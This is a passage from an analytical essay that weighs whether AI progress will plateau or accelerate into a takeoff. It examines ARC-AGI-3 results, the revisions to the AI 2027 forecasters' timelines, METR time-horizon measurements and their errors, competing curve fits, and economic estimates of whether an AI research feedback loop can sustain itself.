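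Results from the next model, GPT-6 Astra, weakened the second reply. In September it scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep notes but gives it no such method. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for planning. It scored 99.9% with a harness that kept the model's reasoning.

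| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | not tested |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (13.3% on public games) | 38.3% on public games |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that the 100% also depended on the special setup. The 70.3% is an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

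Better models and better tooling both mattered, and in September the model mattered more. Switching from Sol to Astra on the standard harness added about 55 points, and changing Astra's harness added another 37. Less expensive systems also showed the ability. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.6% in a public competition with an open model on a single graphics card, and credits many small design choices rather than a single breakthrough.

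The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called Astra's result impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he still expects many problems on open-ended tasks, and the best performance where someone can check the answers. The ARC Prize Foundation had drawn a similar line in March, so the distinction was not invented to explain away Astra's result. Another possible reply is that the model had trained on many similar games. The foundation suspected something similar with the earlier ARC tests, after Google's Gemini 3 correctly used their colour code without being told it in the prompt. New games of an unfamiliar kind would test that reply.

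The result is strong evidence against the belief that AI was still years away from exploring an unfamiliar setting without instructions. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a player learns within minutes whether a level is won, while a researcher may wait months to learn whether an idea was worth pursuing.

The foundation calls the remaining gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target" and makes a new test as AI catches up. This is a sensible way to run a series of tests, and each one can disprove a specific claim. But no score could refute the claim that some gap remains, so a plateau supporter who relies on it has to say which gap will remain and for how long.

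### The changing dates of the *AI 2027* authors

The takeoff camp's best-known forecasts are those of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the years by which each gave an even chance of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that the project announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

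| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025, with *AI 2027* | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

When the authors published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for such AI to arrive, but both thought it would probably arrive later. In early 2026, some newspapers wrongly reported that they had put off a confident prediction of 2027. The newspapers compared that most likely year with medians the authors gave later, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median did move later, though, by about two and a half years in nine months.

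The authors gave reasons for most of the changes. Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 largely because of an argument about the gaps between benchmark success and real work. In April 2026 both men moved their forecasts earlier after models handled longer coding tasks sooner than either had expected.

Lifland and Kokotajlo have also graded their own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90% and admitted clear misses, including its prediction that China would by now have merged its AI projects. Few forecasters open themselves to this much scrutiny. However, the grade depends somewhat on the method, since the 65% is an average over categories of prediction and averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. The August grading also dropped some of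 the older predictions. A good grade for the early part of the scenario is only weak evidence of a takeoff, because the plateau camp expected much the same for those years.

In August the group also reported that three ways of forecasting automated coding gave similar dates, which made it somewhat more confident. It had lost that confidence by 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to an estimate from METR that implied AI was already making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that below 4%. They all now expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

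Their model got this wrong, although the error was in the direction that suits the takeoff view. A 4% event can still support a view if it was even less likely under the other view, but without a figure from the plateau side, nobody can compare the two probabilities. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the model was wrong and look for the reason, but reach no firm conclusion. One of their new forecasts still uses the old model, discarding every simulated future that does not match METR's estimate. This shows what would follow if the model were sound and an unlikely event had happened. But the surprise is also a reason to doubt the model, and they also use simpler extrapolations that depend on it less.

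### Telling a fair revision from an ad hoc one

A revision is ad hoc if its only purpose is to save a view from a particular finding. The quickest check is to find out when the assumption first appeared. An explanation that nobody had mentioned before the result deserves a low probability in the arithmetic above. Newman published the argument about easily described tasks in November 2025, before most of the successes it now has to explain, so it deserves a fair probability.

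A fair revision should also make a prediction that could turn out false. If AI is good mainly at clean tasks, then models with top benchmark scores should disappoint in ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's own index of AI capability, met the group's standard for an employee. This supports the assumption about clean tasks but gives much less support to the plateau view, because takeoff supporters also expect AI to fall short of employees at this stage. To distinguish the two views, the plateau side would have to name research tasks that AI will still fail at several years from now, and tests of open-ended research are relevant to that prediction.

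Researchers can often test a disputed assumption about tooling by changing only the tooling, as OpenAI did with ARC-AGI-3. Until someone does this for computer use, the tooling explanation there is plausible but untested.

An assumption used to dismiss unwelcome results has to apply to welcome ones as well. Someone who dismissed Sol's 7.8% because the harness was poor also has to consider the harness when quoting Astra's 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including its own, had compared those two figures, and that the fair comparison was 7.8% with 62.7%. A sceptic who cited scores below 1% on the standard harness in March has to accept the 62.7% on the same harness in September.

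A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, since anyone who expects to move to a later date next month has reason to move today. Kokotajlo's recorded medians moved earlier from 2018 to 2022, later from then until January 2026, and earlier again after that. These long runs in one direction suggest that he reacted too slowly to the evidence, which is a different fault from explaining it away, though a dozen or so changes are too few to be sure. The revisions also changed only the date. A forecaster can have good reasons to move a date in either direction without ever saying what would count against a takeoff happening at all. Outsiders can check the forecast against such evidence only if the forecaster writes down beforehand what it would be.

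## Extrapolating trends in AI capability

Forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Lifland rely partly on extrapolating from past results. People extend the trend upward if they expect a takeoff and flatten it if they expect a plateau. The trend gives little warning of a ceiling, although anyone can check it against the next model's results.

### How METR measures time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how this is measured. METR uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between a second and about 30 hours. It times paid professionals on the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length (for 2 hours and 8 hours, that is 4 hours).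 When there are no reliable human times, METR estimates the length. The model then tries each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the formula gives a success rate of 50%. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

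A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works alone, which is usually much less. The model's chance of success also varies among four-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

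METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports how long the best models' horizon has taken to double, on the original 170 tasks and on the present 228:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, present tasks | Growth per year, present tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days* | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

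*METR kept the original estimates for the earliest models, which it did not test again.

The forecast depends heavily on the period used to fit the trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings, which would happen in early 2028 at the slowest of these rates and in January 2027 at the fastest. The forecast also depends on the tasks used to measure the horizon. METR's new task set lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made progress since 2023 look faster even though the models were the same.

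### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of test. It combined 37 benchmarks in spring 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Epoch AI gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, chosen to best predict the scores. Two models that took different tests can be compared through a third model that took both tests.

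The scale is arbitrary, like a thermometer's. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before, with the acceleration starting in April 2024. It also found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

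### Why a levelling curve looks exponential at first

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially. A logistic curve, also called a sigmoid, starts the same way but slows as it nears a ceiling. Let E be how many times its starting level the exponential has reached (2 after one doubling, 4 after two), and K the ceiling, also as a multiple of the starting level. The levelling curve has then reached

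level = K × E ÷ (K − 1 + E)

For a ceiling 1,000 times the starting level, this gives:

| Doublings | Exponential | Levelling curve | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 1% |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |

The curve falls below the exponential by roughly the share of the ceiling it has already reached, so at a fifth of the ceiling it is about a fifth below.

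Early data are therefore close to useless for locating a ceiling. Suppose an observer knows the starting level and the early growth rate exactly. An exponential that starts at 1 reaches 32 after five doublings. If the observer measures 30 at that point, the formula gives a ceiling of 465. If the measurement is 31.5, the ceiling is 1,953, and if it is 32, there is no ceiling. METR gives this sensitivity as a reason for not fitting a logistic trend to its time horizons.

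The takeoff side's preferred curves have the same problem. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. With a first doubling of 131 days, the curve would reach infinity in about three and a half years. Growth that would become infinite at a finite date is called hyperbolic. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the curve must fail before then. After five doublings, however, it is still less than twice as high as a steady exponential that began at the same pace.

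### How large the measurement errors are

Thomas Kwa wrote for METR (2026) in January that the error bars on its time horizon estimates have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. They are wider for the newest models. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about a year of progress at the 131-day doubling time.

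Mythos came two months after Opus 4.6. If time horizons had kept doubling every 131 days, Mythos's would have been about 17 hours. Todd used Anthropic's capability index to estimate about 40 hours, which would have been a sharp acceleration. Both numbers are well inside METR's interval, and so is a horizon shorter than Opus 4.6's.

A trend across many models is more precise than the estimate for any one model, because some of the errors cancel. But all the models are tested on the same tasks, so errors in the task lengths don't cancel. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human times. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. METR has therefore probably overestimated the length of the tasks that look longest, which makes the best models seem more capable than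 they are.

A model's estimated horizon can also fall when its results improve. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to about 7 hours. Barry concludes that most reasonable changes to the method would lower recent models' horizons, though usually not below the published intervals. An error that inflates only the newest models' horizons could make steady growth look like acceleration, or hide the beginning of a slowdown.

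METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Its public chart ends with Mythos.

### A plateau with a date

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. The paper used the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025.

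Their first model is a single sigmoid. They estimated its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best horizons in June 2025 were a little over an hour and a half, so the fit implies a ceiling of between three and four hours.

Later models exceeded the ceiling implied by the preprint. METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February, eleven days after the preprint's date, and even the low end of the interval for Mythos is more than twice that ceiling. The switch to a new task set can't explain the gap, because it changed the estimates for recent models by far less.

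The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They fitted the sigmoid to the time horizons themselves, while METR fits its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Without logarithms, a ten-minute error counts the same for a model with a two-hour horizon as for one with a five-minute horizon, so the last few models largely determine the curve. Ge and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested the curves on the same data they had fitted them to.

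Their second model is more interesting. It treats capability as a product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is a model's ability without reasoning, and "reasoning" is the gain from training it to work through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI introduced this kind of training with o1 in September 2024. Each part follows its own sigmoid, and the two γ's are constants that set their weights. Because the parts are multiplied, reasoning can keep the total growing after base ability levels off. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens, unless a new breakthrough arrives.

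Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several sigmoids, each starting later than the last, first grows exponentially and then levels off. The proof gives their case limited support because it can't explain why the growth rate of METR's horizons rose in 2024. The logarithm of a sigmoid bends downward everywhere, so the growth rate in the simplified model in their proof can only fall. The model they fitted can reproduce the rise because it switches reasoning on partway through.

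The July forecast can't be checked against METR's chart, because the chart stopped two months too early. The same problem affects a forecast from early 2026. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to doubling every seven months by the end of the year, once training by trial and error took up a large share of the companies' compute. Other results don't look like a plateau. For example, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply between July and September, though they can't be converted into hours. A defender of the two-part model could say that the newer AI systems contain the breakthrough it allowed for, but without a definition of a breakthrough set beforehand, that reply would fit any result.

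Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are rather than offer a rigorous forecast of their own. I think the evidence supports their narrower point about fragility, even though their first curve failed almost at once.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, responds to the argument that AI progress must plateau because every exponential eventually levels off. He accepts the premise, but it holds whether a curve has one doubling left or thirty, so it doesn't show when progress will slow. Random Chaos' *Why 'all exponentials become sigmoids' is a weak argument against AI scaling* lists some of Alexander's examples of forecasters who repeatedly predicted a slowdown too early, such as those who underestimated the growth of solar power year after year. He chose cases where the forecasters were wrong, however, so they don't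 show how often such forecasts fail.

### Which curves fit best

Jonas Moss tried to let the data choose. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four kinds of growth to METR's results: steady exponential growth, two kinds that speed up, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. Their average forecasts for when the horizon will reach a given length were far apart:

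| Growth in the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Speeding up (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Speeding up (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at some date. The data left his initial guess about the date practically unchanged.

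Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability. One measure was the logarithm of METR's time horizon, on which a straight line means exponential growth in hours. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier models, predicted the results of later ones, then added a data point and repeated the process. This tested the curves on data they had not been fitted to. Epoch AI ranked them mainly by their prediction errors up to six months ahead.

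Epoch AI found that on three measures (its own index, METR's horizon and a collection of mathematics tests), two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not say exactly how fast growth now is. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. On this test, models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

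This is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, at least in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It provides almost no evidence about whether progress will reach a ceiling, because none of the eight curves has one. A curve that predicts well for six months can also be badly wrong after three years.

Small differences in assumptions about acceleration have large effects over such periods. Kwa points to a parameter in the AI Futures Project's model that sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. Changing this parameter moves the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data from which to estimate it.

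### The problem of the vertical axis

So far this has assumed that hours are the right unit. Suppose five models in a row have horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, with β at 1. METR's formula also gives their success rates on one-hour tasks:

| Model | Horizon in hours | Doublings since the first | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 80% |
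| Fourth | 8 | 3 | 89% |
| Fifth | 16 | 4 | 94% |

All three columns describe the same models, but progress accelerates in the first, is steady in the second and slows down in the third. Accurate charts of the same models can therefore suggest a takeoff if they plot hours, or a plateau if they plot success rates.

The Epoch index behaves more like the middle column, so a straight line on its chart can describe the same progress as an explosive curve on METR's. Whether a curve has an inflection point also depends on the unit. Ge and colleagues' first curve has one in June 2025 when plotted in minutes, but none when plotted as the logarithm of minutes, because it then slows from the start.

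Changing the scale used to measure capability doesn't change which of two models is better. If models stop improving altogether, the trend line goes flat on every scale whose maximum they haven't reached. But a slowdown, which would be the early warning of a plateau, can disappear when the scale changes.

METR's answer is to tie capability to human working time, a measure from outside AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) examines how well this works. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AI systems in the data, and predicted results on tasks they had held back. Their estimates beat a version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures they used, although for most individual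 systems the difference was too small to be sure of.

Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes turned out to be about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and their rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of the models' relative ability than of how many hours of work they can do.

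They are more worried about tasks longer than 30 hours, if enough of them can be built. Difficulty might increase steeply with length among these tasks, and horizons would then stall even though AI kept improving as before. This could be mistaken for a plateau. Difficulty might also hardly increase at all, in which case horizons would rise sharply and could be mistaken for a takeoff.

### What a trend can rule out

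A trend is strong evidence against a ceiling that models have already passed, such as a limit of four hours, but it reveals little about higher ceilings. Sixteen hours is about 10% of a working month and under 1% of a working year of 2,000 hours. If AI is going to level off at projects that take a person a year, the rule about shortfalls implies that its horizon should so far have followed the exponential to within about 1%, and METR can't measure horizons that precisely. The record up to May 2026 is therefore about equally likely under that kind of plateau and under steady exponential growth.

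Notice of a plateau would be short even with better measurements. If METR could detect a 20% shortfall from the trend, it would do so when the horizon reached a fifth of its ceiling. The horizon would reach half its ceiling about nine months later, the time two doublings take at the 131-day rate.

For a government preparing for a takeoff, it is more important to know how soon it could notice accelerating growth. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 131 days, the curve reaches twice the level of a steady exponential about two years before it would become infinite. That is enough time for the government in the earlier example, which needs eighteen months. If each doubling takes 20% less time, the curve reaches that level only about nine months before it would become infinite.

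Extrapolating a trend also assumes that whatever produced the past growth will continue. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the compute behind AI models has historically grown by a factor of three to four a year, and doubts that companies could afford to keep increasing it at that rate after 2030. Slower growth in compute would flatten the trend, but AI may meanwhile begin to do the work that human researchers did during the years on the chart, which would steepen it. The size of both effects depends on how much progress additional research effort produces, which can't be determined from the trend line alone.

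## Estimating whether the feedback loop is strong enough

A trend line mixes the effects of more compute, more researchers and better AI. To find out whether AI alone could keep progress accelerating, economists try to separate these causes and estimate how much each improvement contributes to the next.

### The condition for acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops that start from algorithmic efficiency. In one, discovering a method can make the next one easier to find by providing a better tool, or harder to find by using up an easy idea. In the other, the core feedback loop, better methods produce a more capable model from the same compute, and that model helps to find still better methods.

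The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. Together the loops give

total elasticity = a + b × c

Here a is the percentage by which the pace of improvement changes when efficiency rises by 1% and AI helps no more than before. In the core loop, a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by c percent, and a 1% rise in capability raises the pace of improvement by b percent, so the loop's strength is b × c.

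Progress accelerates by itself when the total exceeds 1, because the growth rate is the pace of improvement divided by the level of efficiency already reached. If efficiency rises by 1% and the pace rises by 1.1%, the growth rate goes up slightly, and it goes up again at the next step. If the pace rises by only 0.9%, the growth rate falls. If a and c are both 0.5, the total is 0.9 when b is 0.8 and 1.1 when b is 1.2.

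Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration if it happens with no growth in human labour or compute. Full automation of research is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Without help from AI, the total is just *a*, which is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. Those industries have progressed steadily only by using more and more researchers.

### Just above and just below the threshold

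Let A be efficiency, starting at 1, and let it improve at a pace of Aᵉ, where e is the total elasticity. At time t it has reached

A = (1 + (1 − e) × t)^(1/(1 − e))

unless e is exactly 1, in which case growth is exponential.

| Time | e = 0.9 | e = 1 | e = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite |

The two outer columns end very differently, but they are only 11% apart at time 1 and 50% apart at time 2. If efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year, one unit of time is about 11 months. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of that growth ranging from 1.5 to 10 times a year, so nobody could detect an 11% difference today.

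The weaker loop also looks impressive at first. At e = 0.9, efficiency rises 58-fold by time 5, and each step adds more than the one before. The weakening shows only in the growth rate, which has fallen by a third by then, whereas at e = 1.1 it has doubled. A much stronger loop would be easier to recognise but would leave less time. At e = 1.5, the modelled efficiency becomes infinite at time 2, less than two years after the start.

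The equation gives an infinite value because it assumes that every improvement starts helping at once. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a related limit using a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. It compares how much a gain in AI ability speeds up later research with how much harder that research has become. Even with unlimited research effort, a small gain can multiply by at most this number in each development cycle. If the number is 1.5 and each new model takes six months, the gain grows at most 2.25-fold in a year.

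### How strong the loop is now

To apply their condition to real companies, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI agents and compute for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. With some rearrangement, the condition becomes

return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. The paper sets it at about 1, because efficiency, staff and compute have each roughly tripled every year. For the last term, the paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

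They have almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they calculate how large it would have to be. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. If each point adds 15% to research effort, that gain increases effort by about 1%. With a return of 1, the extra effort produces another 1% gain in efficiency, just enough to keep the loop going. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models made its research 15% more productive.

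The actual gain seems to be lower than 15% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift from AI in engineering. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, while 15% a point would have meant a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high. A researcher's uplift also overstates the gain to research as a whole, because labour is only one of the inputs to research.

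However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Suppose the first ten points made researchers 1.2 times as productive and the last six raised that to 4 times. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last six points would have added 22%, well above the threshold. Nobody has published a series of measurements that would rule this out.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. It depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing. The table below shows the threshold recalculated for the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with their other inputs unchanged.

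| Growth of efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain needed per index point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% | No |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% | No |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% | No |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% | No |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.10 | 7% | Yes |

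The highest published rate therefore reverses the conclusion. The growth rate of total research effort is also uncertain, and a higher figure would have the opposite effect. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing sixfold a year instead of threefold, each point would have to add 25%.

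In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their result is some evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself in mid-2026, but both views predicted that, so it does little to show which is right.

### Returns to software research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) covers a later stage, when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. The last two terms of the condition then multiply to 1, leaving only the return to research, usually written r.

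If r is 2, doubling the total research done so far doubles efficiency twice, so the company has four times as many AI researchers for the next doubling. If r is 0.5, it has only 1.4 times as many, and the next doubling takes longer than the last.

To estimate r, Forethought compared growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. The compute needed to train a language model to a given level had been halving about every 8 months, and the cost of running one had been halving in under 4 months. The first figure leaves out improvements made after the initial training, while the second includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought took a middle value of 6 months and concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than research effort, which would put r above 1.

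*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects this estimate and others, including a second from Forethought, two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and one that Ege Erdil and colleagues made from the history of chess programs.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, first | several | none given | 1–4 |
| Forethought, second | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
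| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but three of the five ranges include values both above and below 1. Ho and Whitfill put little trust in such figures. One of their measures of research input, the number of papers on language processing, misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which came largely from computer vision. Counting only the staff and compute of AI companies leaves out universities. If research has grown more slowly outside the companies than inside them, total research input has grown more slowly than measured, and r is higher than estimated.

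The output data are also poor. Researchers have only an average rate of software progress over several years, not yearly figures, so they have to assume the rate was constant, although reasoning models may have raised it.

The choice of input alone can move an estimate across the threshold. Efficiency that triples every year grows at a continuous rate of 1.10. OpenAI's staff has grown at 0.85, which gives an r of 1.29. If compute for experiments counts as an input too, research effort has grown at about 1.15 and r is 0.96. (If that compute stopped growing and extra AI labour could only partly make up for it, Ho and Whitfill would cut all of their estimates by two thirds, which puts every one of them below 1.)

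Ho and Whitfill also object to applying the economic model behind r so far outside the conditions it was built for. Economists developed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply the number of researchers by thousands within a few years, and we have no data on how research responds to that. They therefore want experiments, such as randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets.

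### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Most of these models treat many weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. Tadepalli points out that, on that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

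An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, as in the Amdahl model. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own return, and the smaller return determines whether growth keeps accelerating.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 by the 0.86 at which research staff has grown, which gives a return of 1.07. Capability is harder, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. He uses the growth of METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer:

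capability return = (k × s × horizon growth) ÷ ((1 − σ) × research growth)

The parameter k (1.31) describes how working time divides between short and long tasks. At this value, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over 60% of the work that people still do. The parameter s (0.46) is the share of horizon growth that comes from better software rather than more compute, and σ (0.61) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With the horizon growing at 1.93, these values give a return of about 3.5.

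| Return | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on how he chose the ranges, and the model leaves out compute for experiments.

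The result is consistent with the 9% estimate because the loop can be too weak to sustain itself now and still pass the threshold once AI does more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop sustains itself at today's level of AI help, while Tadepalli asks what would eventually happen if returns stayed at their past level.

Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about its growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome. Tadepalli averages four estimates of that growth. Three are between 0.92 and 1.17, but the fourth is 0.09 because it counts only improvements that help models of every size equally. Excluding it would raise the central return from 1.07 to about 1.26. The choice of which improvements to count can therefore affect the estimate more than another year of data would.

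The capability return looks safer, but the estimate rests on little evidence. Tadepalli fits k to only 15 tasks, all of which take people longer than four hours. When he includes tasks longer than one hour, k falls to 0.52 and the return to about 1.4. If tasks also cannot replace one another at all (σ = 0), the return falls to 0.54.

The efficiency estimate should change a reader's view only slightly, according to a rough calculation. Suppose the true return is 2 if the takeoff view is right and 0.5 if the plateau view is right, and treat the range of 0.45 to 2.52 as measurement error. An estimate of 1.07 is then about 1.6 times as likely under the takeoff view. A reader who gave the takeoff view a 20% probability would raise it to 29%.

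### The case for diminishing returns

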